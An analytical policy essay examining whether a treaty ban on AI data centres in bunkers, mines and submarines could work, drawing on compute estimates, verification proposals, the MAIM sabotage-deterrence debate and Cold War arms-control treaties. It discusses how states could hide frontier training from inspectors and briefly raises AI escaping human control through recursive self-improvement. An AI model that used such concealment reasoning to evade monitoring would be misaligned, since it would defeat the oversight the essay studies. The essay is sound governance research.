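# Banning data centres in bunkers and on submarines: could states show that they are not developing frontier AI in secret?

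## What secret and hardened AI development would mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. It is developed in data centres, which house computers with their power supply and cooling. Researchers and some politicians have proposed international agreements that would limit frontier AI development or attach safety conditions to it, because they fear that the technology could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Most of these proposals would work by controlling the computers. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

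This kind of control depends on the parties knowing where the computers are. A government that meant to cheat might hide some of them from its rivals, and one that feared attack might put them under rock or reinforced concrete. One response to both is a siting ban, which would forbid AI data centres in bunkers, in mines, on the seabed and aboard submarines. Whether a ban would achieve anything depends first on what a hidden site would have to contain.

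### What a frontier training run needs

A training run is the long calculation in which a model learns from data. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and says that companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. Experiments and abandoned models took the rest.

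Some developers use less computation. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models his company released that year took under 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Smaller training runs matter here because they fit into smaller buildings.

During training, each chip holds part of the model or a share of the data and must exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. According to Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, cheap copper cables reach about 3 metres and ordinary optical links about 50, while links that reach 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost two and a half times as much. Companies therefore pack chips tightly into one building or campus, but they do this for efficiency, which a cheat might care less about.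 Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state breaking a ban on large training runs would do so covertly and might spread the work over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

Densely packed AI chips produce a lot of heat. A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a background paper from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers, visible from satellites, release it outdoors.

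The last requirement is people. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on it in July 2025, most of a year before completion, and a finished site still needs technicians because parts keep failing. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link in a new cluster of 100,000 chips fails on average once in five years, a link will fail somewhere in the cluster after roughly 26 minutes. Software can work around many such faults, but others need somebody to unplug a part and replace it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 model, for which a run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

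### From chips to megawatts

Chips of different makes and years differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's total by dividing the peak number of operations its chips can perform each second by the H100's figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Both figures are for an 8-bit number format, which most frontier training now uses. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, so two sites with the same count may not be equally good at training.

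Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 100 days. At that rate a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 17 days. With 10,000 H100s it would take about five and a half months, if the smaller cluster ran as efficiently.

Power follows from the chip count. One H100 draws 700 watts. The processors, network cards and power supplies in its server add about 575 watts per chip, and switches, storage and other equipment add roughly another tenth:

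100,000 × (700 W + 575 W) × 1.1 ≈ 140 MW

Patel and Nishball round this up to about 150 megawatts (MW), and Teague and colleagues use the same figure. The figure covers all the computing equipment, including server and network overheads, and works out to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, or 15 MW for 10,000. To add cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others, which would bring a land site with 100,000 H100s to 180–210 MW at the grid connection. For Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the overheads together and finds that a whole site draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips alone.

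The rule of thumb is based on an older chip. In Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres, Colossus 2, the site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW of computing equipment and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 85 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses other chips, needs about 127 MW for the same amount. A hidden site with a fixed power supply could thus hold more compute with each generation of chips, and a treaty limit written in megawatts would allow more compute over time unless the parties kept revising it.

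### Secret and hardened are different properties

The word "bunker" suggests a place that is both unknown and bombproof, and discussions of covert AI projects often run the two together. They come apart easily. A site is secret when other states do not know of it. It is hardened when they could not readily damage it even if they knew exactly where it was. Each property can occur without the other:

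| | Exposed to attack | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to others** | Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose location and power Epoch AI publishes | A commercial data centre in a former military bunker, openly advertised by its owner |
| **Secret** | An unreported cluster of chips inside an ordinary-looking factory | An unreported cluster in a disused mine |

The examples in the bottom row are hypothetical, but the factory is plausible. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built the first Colossus in an old Memphis factory in 122 days, and Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. The company did not try to disguise the site, and the cooling plant and gas turbines would have made that difficult, but the case shows that frontier training does not need a purpose-built building. Teague and colleagues consider disguised industrial sites and underground sites on land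 more likely routes for evasion than the seabed.

Secrecy and hardening both come in degrees. Secrecy can cover a site's existence, its purpose or its user, and an outsider may know one but not the others. Epoch AI, for example, has mapped data centres in detail without being able to establish which company trains models there. Hardening depends on the attacker's weapons and on what remains exposed. A cluster deep in a mountain still needs a power supply and a way to release its heat, and either may be easier to hit than the chips.

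Secret and hardened sites differ most once they are discovered. If a rival finds chips hidden in a factory, it can inspect them, expose them or, at worst, destroy them, but chips in a mine are still protected after they are found. A bunker that its owner has reported is a fairly minor problem for inspectors as long as the owner lets them in. If the owner shuts them out, the other parties would know of a likely violation but have few ways to stop it. Deterrence schemes such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, require sites to be both known and vulnerable to attack.

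### Which agreements a hidden site would defeat

No treaty limits frontier AI today, and talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. In November 2026 their leaders agreed verbally that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the written statements left this out, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current name for all AI.) President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". An emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was under discussion but not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

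Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families. A hidden data centre most threatens the family they call "regulate", in which states accept common rules on developing and using AI. A warning channel would still work well enough if one party had a hidden data centre. So would an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks or to pool resources for a common project, since the parties could see what they received.

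A siting ban is about the narrowest rule of this sort. It would leave states free to train any model they liked, as long as they did so in the open. A hidden bunker would breach the ban directly, and the ban would make it a greater advantage to its owner, because everyone else would have moved their chips to places that rivals can watch and reach. A duty to report all large data centres would fail less noticeably, because the list would look complete and its readers could not tell that a site was missing.

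Other agreements would govern what happens inside data centres. States might agree, for example, to put a model into wide use only after tests had shown that its risks were manageable, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests. A model from a hidden site would never be submitted for testing. More sweeping agreements would limit training itself. To verify such limits, Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which each data centre logs what its chips have done, inspectors check the log, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Even if this method worked perfectly at every declared site, 10,000 H100s at an undeclared one, drawing about 15 MW, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under six months.

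Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a shared ceiling on training based on pretraining loss rather than the number of operations. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that later training can raise a model's abilities a good deal without changing this number. Satellites cannot measure pretraining loss, so a loss ceiling would depend even more heavily on access to every site. Proposals to restrict research as well as computing face the same difficulty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 checking methods in four groups, one of which covers covert projects.

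A hidden site does more damage under a stricter agreement. If every party may keep a million chips, a secret 10,000 will rarely change who is ahead, but if the parties have stopped frontier training altogether, the same 10,000 could give one of them a model that nobody else has. Harack and colleagues add a reason for caution by assuming, with deliberate pessimism, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Strong suspicion may be enough to weaken an agreement even if nobody cheats. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage.

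### How states would check

Verification means the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others comply. Scher and Thiergart define its tools as those that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. These tools can raise confidence to different degrees, but none can prove that a country contains no secret data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, similarly describes verification as letting countries pursue shared safety commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them.

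Much of the verification would happen at declared facilities, which a state has reported under an agreement and opened to checks. Inspectors there could count chips, install cameras and examine logs. An undeclared data centre is one that a state should have reported under the agreement but has not. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that there is no undeclared computing on a scale that matters.

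Nuclear inspectors can miss a secret programme if they check only declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards for the sole purpose of verifying that they keep their obligations. For two decades, the IAEA concentrated on material and facilities that governments had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq, a country under its safeguards.

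States can look beyond the declared sites with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, used without the other side's cooperation. Harack and colleagues call these unilateral methods and think they can reveal a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips or power plants, but are of limited use for learning what a computer is calculating. Baker and colleagues also note that third parties find intelligence hard to check. A government that accuses another of hiding a data centre may be unable to show its evidence.

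Finding undeclared sites is the least developed part of existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposed agreements and found that they focused more on policing known sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, with satellites perhaps unable to detect sites below about 10 MW.

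That leaves a government considering a siting ban with two questions. Can other states find hidden sites large enough to matter, whether in factories, under mountains or at sea? And would banning data centres in bunkers, in mines, on the seabed and on submarines help them do so, or would it mostly restrict states that were not hiding data centres?

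## Why a rival would want AI sites to stay visible and vulnerable

Inspections can keep an AI site visible, but MAIM also requires it to be vulnerable, so that a rival could disable a project it feared. The main strategic purpose of a siting ban is to keep sites vulnerable.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and responded to criticism of it.

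If only one state had superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every domain, it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. It could promise to use its lead peacefully, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards.

The lead could also appear suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved and each generation designs the next. A country that was slightly ahead when this started might end up far ahead. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would give even its allies a reason to intervene.

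States that understood this would sabotage a threatening project before it succeeded. They might hack into a training run to corrupt it or, in the extreme case, fire missiles at a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja consider current projects easy to disrupt because AI companies guard their secrets poorly, the supply of the best chips is fragile, and the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to be put underground easily. If every leading state expects sabotage, none should rush to build superintelligence, and development should go at a pace that rivals can tolerate.

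To maintain the arrangement, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tell each other which projects would provoke them, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and open their AI work to verification. They also ask states to avoid hardening AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the original proposal included building data centres in rural areas, where a strike would not kill civilians.

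The request about hardening is looser than a siting ban, because it names no forbidden places and depends on how a rival would interpret the construction work. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state refused talks and transparency and hardened its project anyway, other states would have ample proof of hostile intent and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, goes further and suggests that a country could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. This would amount to one state imposing a siting ban on another by threat, without a treaty.

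### When a strike pays

Some simple arithmetic shows how a bunker could provoke the attack it is meant to survive. Suppose that a state is deciding whether to strike a rival's AI project. Let p be the chance that the project will succeed, s the chance that a strike would stop it, L the loss that the state would suffer if it succeeded, and C the cost of striking, including any retaliation. Striking is better than doing nothing when

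p × s × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 15. At an exposed site, where s might be 0.8, the left side is 24, so the rival gains by striking. A bunker that cuts s to 0.2 lowers the left side to 6, and a strike is no longer worthwhile. The finished bunker protects its owner, but during construction the rival can still make a net gain of 9 (24 minus 15) by striking, and it can see that this opportunity is disappearing.

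On these numbers, however, the rival would gain by striking an exposed site even if nobody were planning a bunker, which hardly sounds stable. The option of waiting could hold it back. Suppose the rival will learn later, but still in time to act, whether the project will succeed. There is a 70% chance that it will find it doesn't need to strike. In the other 30% of cases, a strike gains 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 65 = 19.5, about twice as much as striking now. If a bunker will be finished before the rival learns this, a late strike gains only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

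| | Value of striking now | Value of waiting for better information |
|---|---|---|
| The site will stay exposed | 9 | 19.5 |
| A bunker will be finished first | 9 | 1.5 |

A rival that would have waited now has a reason to strike before the bunker is ready. The digging may also lead it to conclude that nobody would spend so much on an ordinary data centre. If it therefore raises p to 0.6, striking now is worth 33.

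Waiting makes sense for the rival only if it is likely enough to be warned in time. If its chance of learning the truth in time is q, waiting while a site is exposed is worth q × 19.5. This is less than the 9 it gets from striking early when q is below about 46%. A state with poor intelligence would then strike early even if the other side had left every site in the open. Sites therefore have to be visible as well as vulnerable for this kind of deterrence to be stable.

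The result also depends heavily on C, which is the hardest value to estimate because it includes the risk of war. With C = 30, a strike on mere suspicion loses 6, so the rival leaves an exposed site alone unless it learns that the project is succeeding, in which case striking gains 50. Supporters of MAIM hope for this behaviour. A bunker would end it, because a late strike would then be a net loss and the rival would have no good time to act. So a bunker provokes a strike if C is low and protects the project if C is high.

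Hiding a site also lowers s, because the rival has to find it first. If the rival has a one-in-four chance of finding the site and a 0.8 chance of then destroying it, s is 0.2, the same as for the bunker. But once the rival finds the site, s returns to 0.8, and the rival has also just learned that its opponent was hiding something. That makes the discovery of a secret but unprotected data centre particularly dangerous.

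### The case for protecting AI sites

Several researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, draw nearly the opposite conclusion about hardening. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sets out a state's options for averting a preventive attack, meaning one intended to halt its AI progress before that progress becomes a threat. The state could protect its sites so that attacks would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure the rival that it has no need to attack.

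Hardening and concealment both belong to the protective approach, and they work whether or not the rival believes anybody's promises. They also help against sabotage that is hard to trace, where threats of punishment are weak because the attacker expects to escape blame. Most protective measures give their owner little new ability to attack others, so Mueller thinks they need not make a rival feel much less safe. But the owner pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can pick whatever remains unprotected.

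Mueller recognises that, under MAIM, a state cannot both fully protect its sites to deter attack and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. He notes that an owner might even place valuable assets close to civilians to make the threat of retaliation more believable. MAIM's remote sites are instead supposed to keep a strike from escalating.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it in a first strike. He combines this with better intelligence, enough investment to keep up, and formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience at the centre. They want the United States to be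 able to withstand the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, however the race towards it turns out.

Both proposals borrow from nuclear history. Missiles that sit unprotected at a known location tempt an enemy to destroy them first, and their owner may feel pressure to launch them before that happens. Putting missiles in reinforced concrete silos and on submarines reduced the temptation, because enough would survive an attack to hit back. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a secure second strike and usually credit it with keeping the Cold War stable. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses this logic by basing peace on a standing threat of first strikes.

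The arithmetic above partly supports him. If both powers already had well-protected AI sites, neither would be about to lose its chance to attack, and neither would gain much by attacking. Reaching that point is difficult because the sites would be exposed during construction. The no-attack commitments are meant to cover that period, among others, but Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

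### Is a data centre like a missile silo?

A missile silo protects its owner's ability to hit back. A state can have that ability without taking it away from anyone else, and two rivals are arguably both safer when each has it. An AI project that aims at dominance is different, because its success could leave the other side with no effective reply, so protecting the project means protecting an attempt to end that balance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs in structure from nuclear deterrence, since it works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If that comparison holds, the closest nuclear parallel to a bunkered AI project would be Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain that the United States bombed in June 2025.

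This reply assumes that an AI project could give a state dominance over a nuclear power. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, in an operation it could never rehearse realistically. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling or underwater drones. AGI might still make conventional wars more lopsided, but Fearon doubts it would let anyone conquer or easily coerce a well-armed nuclear state.

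The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, has published a less certain view. Very advanced AI might make submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, for instance by detecting submarines' faint wakes, which would remove one of the things nuclear deterrence depends on. It could also help the side that is hiding, for example by running swarms of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Either side's advantage might be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

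If Fearon is right, L is much smaller than 100 for a nuclear power, and a bunkered AI site gives its rivals less to fear. But Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual pace of progress, and he mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose everything could still attack.

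Another reason Mazarr doubts that the critical moment will come is that he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single threshold that would let one country dominate the rest. Discoveries would still need testing and factories would still need building. If he is right, rivals would have time to adapt and little reason to fear a protected site. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. This is probably the most important disagreement for a siting ban, because hardening looks sensible if progress is gradual but alarming if the leader can pull away within months.

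The comparison is also hard to apply in practice, because a missile silo has a clear purpose, whereas the same chips can train a model that its owner hopes will bring dominance or run a model that defends military networks. A state that relied on AI for its defence would have reason to protect the computers that run it, just as it protects its missiles in silos. From outside, the two uses would look much the same, and a rival that could not get into the bunker would probably assume that the state was seeking dominance.

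### Would rivals see enough, and would they act?

Critics of MAIM also argue that states could not see what they need to see. Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary gives four reasons. First, chips, compute and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built at comparatively low cost. Second, progress can come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track. Third, development takes place at many companies and sites. Fourth, the spying needed to follow it could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who can watch a project can often steal from it.

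States could misjudge a rival's AI progress in either direction. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, they don't notice a new type of model until it is too late. He fears that each side would try to attack first because it expected the other to attack on a suspicion. This situation corresponds to a low value of q in the model above.

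The Modern War Institute compares the problem with the early atomic age. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe the result. Training the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave any such physical trace.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would help. This answer is incomplete, because ignorance does more harm when states have planned in advance to act on their suspicions. Moving data centres out of bunkers would help rivals count buildings and estimate their power use, but it would not help them detect a better algorithm.

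Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think it clearly lacks four: an unmistakable red line, clear warning, certainty about who is responsible for an attack, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are in doubt, including whether an attack would work at all, since a determined state could spread its training over several places or put it underground. They also worry that the leading state could add a little compute at a time, so its rival would never have an obvious moment to object.

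Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage under MAIM does not need to punish an attacker, so it matters less whether anyone can trace it.

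A siting ban would draw a somewhat clearer line than either side offers here. Governments could argue for months over whether AI systems were doing research "fully autonomously", but whether chips are under a hundred metres of rock is a simpler question. But the line would have little to do with how dangerous the work was. The ban would prohibit a small bunkered cluster serving a hospital while allowing a huge surface site running automated research.

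David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that greater transparency would let states draw their lines earlier if the fast scenario proved right. They accept that some states might keep racing anyway.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND, object that the threat of sabotage does little to deter a state from trying, because the state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged. Abecassis makes a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defence. They also expect that a state would not try at all if it foresaw the whole series of responses. These replies don't fully answer the objection,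 because a state that thinks it has a fair chance of finishing before it is sabotaged might still take the risk.

The RAND group also doubts that the threat is believable. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney say that even a cyberattack might be too risky, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. They sketch an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI sites and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination.

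Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three links, assuming that the United States is in the lead. He gives 70% to Beijing foreseeing its own loss of power, 60% to its then causing a serious delay by sabotage, and 60% to Washington giving way, which multiply to about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the links are probably not independent, since a government that expected Washington to fight back would be less likely to attempt sabotage. Delaney also shows that advice on siting depends on the outcome one prefers. Supporters of MAIM would choose isolated, exposed sites, while people who want the United States to win the race would harden sites and spread out the training. A ban on bunkers and submarines would therefore favour the supporters of MAIM.

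### What strikes on compute would achieve

Most people in this debate assume that an attack would stop a project. States attacked data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but nobody has tried to destroy a great power's AI industry. One researcher built a numerical model of such an attack that year. It covers missiles and other physical strikes on compute, but not cyberattacks or attacks on people.

The model starts with a forecast of the world's AI compute and uses Epoch AI's data to divide it among countries and sites. China's share is about 14% at first and 9% by the time of the strike, assuming Washington has closed some of China's routes to foreign chips by then. The researcher then sets a target, such as the compute needed for a superhuman AI researcher or for superintelligence. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach the target, so a country can keep progressing with less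 hardware. An attack removes some of the compute, and the delay is the extra time the country then takes to reach the target.

Destroying half, or even 90%, of a country's existing compute has little effect in the model. The industry is growing so fast that new chips soon replace the loss. Attacking the few factories that make and package the most advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because most of the compute that will ever exist has yet to be built. But such attacks work best years before anybody has built a frightening AI model. By the time a government had strong evidence of danger, the defender would have installed most of the chips it needed.

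Doing both at once keeps the strikes useful for longer without adding much to the peak delay. In the harshest scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of new compute each month, indefinitely. The researcher estimates a delay of roughly one to five years across the scenarios. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario gave a delay of more than three years.

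The defender can also recover some of the lost time by pooling its surviving compute. If the government gives the leading company 90% of that compute, to use only for AI research, the combined attack on data centres and chip factories loses nearly all its effect. After an attack on chip factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, by a conservative estimate, and some of them contain several buildings. The researcher considers this enormously difficult against a nuclear power and close to impossible for China, which has fewer ways to strike at long range and would face more targets. A siting ban would therefore leave China more vulnerable than the United States. China would give up a way to protect sites that the United States has some chance of destroying, and in return American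 sites would stay in the open, where China could still barely reach them.

These results rest on forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress, either of which could be badly wrong, and on the assumption that the defender pays whatever it takes to rebuild. Investors might refuse to finance data centres that had become military targets. Still, the results suggest that a strike would delay a determined state but not stop it. In the arithmetic above, if a delay spared the attacker only a quarter of L, an attack on an exposed site would be worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 25 = 6, no more than an attack on the bunker was worth before, and vulnerable sites would deter much less than the original figures implied.

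The researcher also warns that an attack would encourage the victim to disperse its projects into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control, and to work on weapons that could defeat the attacker. Supporters of a siting ban can reasonably hope that it would keep rivals calm enough to wait, but it would be unlikely to survive an attack, because the victim would have a strong reason to move its remaining chips underground.

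## Treaties that restricted where weapons could be placed

Several treaties have limited where states may put, test or make weapons, though none limits where they may put computers. Most of these treaties date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other and relied mainly on satellites to check compliance. The best evidence on whether a ban on data centres in bunkers and on submarines could work is how long those limits lasted and why.

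### The test ban and the seabed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. They had spent five years trying to agree on a complete ban. Aircraft could collect the fallout from a test in the air, but the seismometers of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Washington eventually reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, but Moscow suspected that the inspectors would be spies and offered no more than three. The two sides reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

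The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no inspection clause, and each party checks the others with its own instruments. It is still in force, and it ended American and Soviet testing in the open air. But both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and the later tests were all underground. Seismic monitors can now detect underground explosions of less than a kiloton in much of the world, but the 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

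The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty permitted underground nuclear tests, which they could not verify. A ban on data centres in bunkers and on submarines would take the opposite approach by forbidding them where other states would find them hardest to detect.

The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971, restricted weapons in a hidden place. Its parties promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed, according to the text published by NTI, an American non-proliferation group. The ban also covers launchers and other facilities specifically designed for such weapons. It applies beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and each party may check on the others by its own means, with another party's help or through international procedures, according to *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a guide from the Federation of American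 Scientists.

Washington and Moscow disagreed about verification, as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* notes, and about how much to ban. The Soviet Union proposed in 1969 to keep all military installations off the seabed and open everything there to inspection. The United States, which had microphones on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, refused. The final text lets parties observe each other's activities beyond the coastal zone as long as they do not interfere.

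The Seabed Treaty does not mention submarines. American officials explained that a submarine counted as a ship, even when resting on the bottom. A submarine carrying 16 nuclear missiles could therefore legally lie on a stretch of seabed where a single fixed launcher would have violated the treaty. A siting ban that copied this wording would cover an underwater data centre far out at sea, but not one in its owner's coastal waters or servers aboard a submarine.

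Nobody is known to have broken the Seabed Treaty since it entered into force in May 1972. President Nixon had hoped it would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. The parties gave up very little, though, because submarines could do the same job as seabed weapons and were harder to find. The treaty's clean record is therefore weak evidence that states would obey a ban on something they wanted.

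### Missile defences that could move

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted something that both sides wanted. It limited defences against long-range missiles so that each country could still retaliate after an attack. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one defended area with 100 launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The parties also promised in Article V, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land.

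An analysis published by FAS explains this ban as a way to reduce the pressure that new technology put on the strategic balance. The ban also made launchers easier to count. A satellite could photograph 100 launchers at a fixed site, but launchers on ships or trucks could have multiplied until they covered the whole country.

Under Article XII of the treaty, each side would verify compliance using its national technical means, and neither would interfere with the other's. Both also agreed not to use deliberate concealment that impeded this verification, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. A factory that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof, while a new cover meant to hide a launch site from satellites would have been a violation.

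Even with these rules, satellites could verify only what happened outdoors. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the ban on development applied only from field testing onward, partly because the other side could observe such tests. Laboratory work on a mobile system remained legal.

The best-known violation broke a rule about where radars could be built. Radars that gave early warning of missile attack had to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar deep inside it could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The same radar would have been legal on the coast. Although its location was easy to establish from orbit, the dispute lasted six years, until the Soviet government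 admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty and then dismantled it.

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. The treaty had banned sea-based missile defences for 30 years, but the United States decided that it needed them. It later put interceptors on warships, and in 2020 an interceptor launched from one of these ships destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile.

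### Counting missiles that move

By the 1980s the Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles on trucks and trains. They were hard to find, and so likely to survive an attack, but also hard to count. The United States first proposed banning them, which would have been a kind of siting ban, but later dropped the demand. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in 1991, allowed mobile missiles under rules that made it possible to count them.

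The *START Treaty* (US State Department) allowed each side 6,000 warheads on its deployed missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile land-based missiles. Counting began at the factory in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union and later Russia assembled mobile missiles. American monitors lived there for about two decades and watched what left the gate. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and when missiles moved between facilities or changed status, the owner had to report their identifiers and locations. The *Notification Protocol* (US State Department) also required coordinates for bases, deployment areas and the entrances of rail garrisons.

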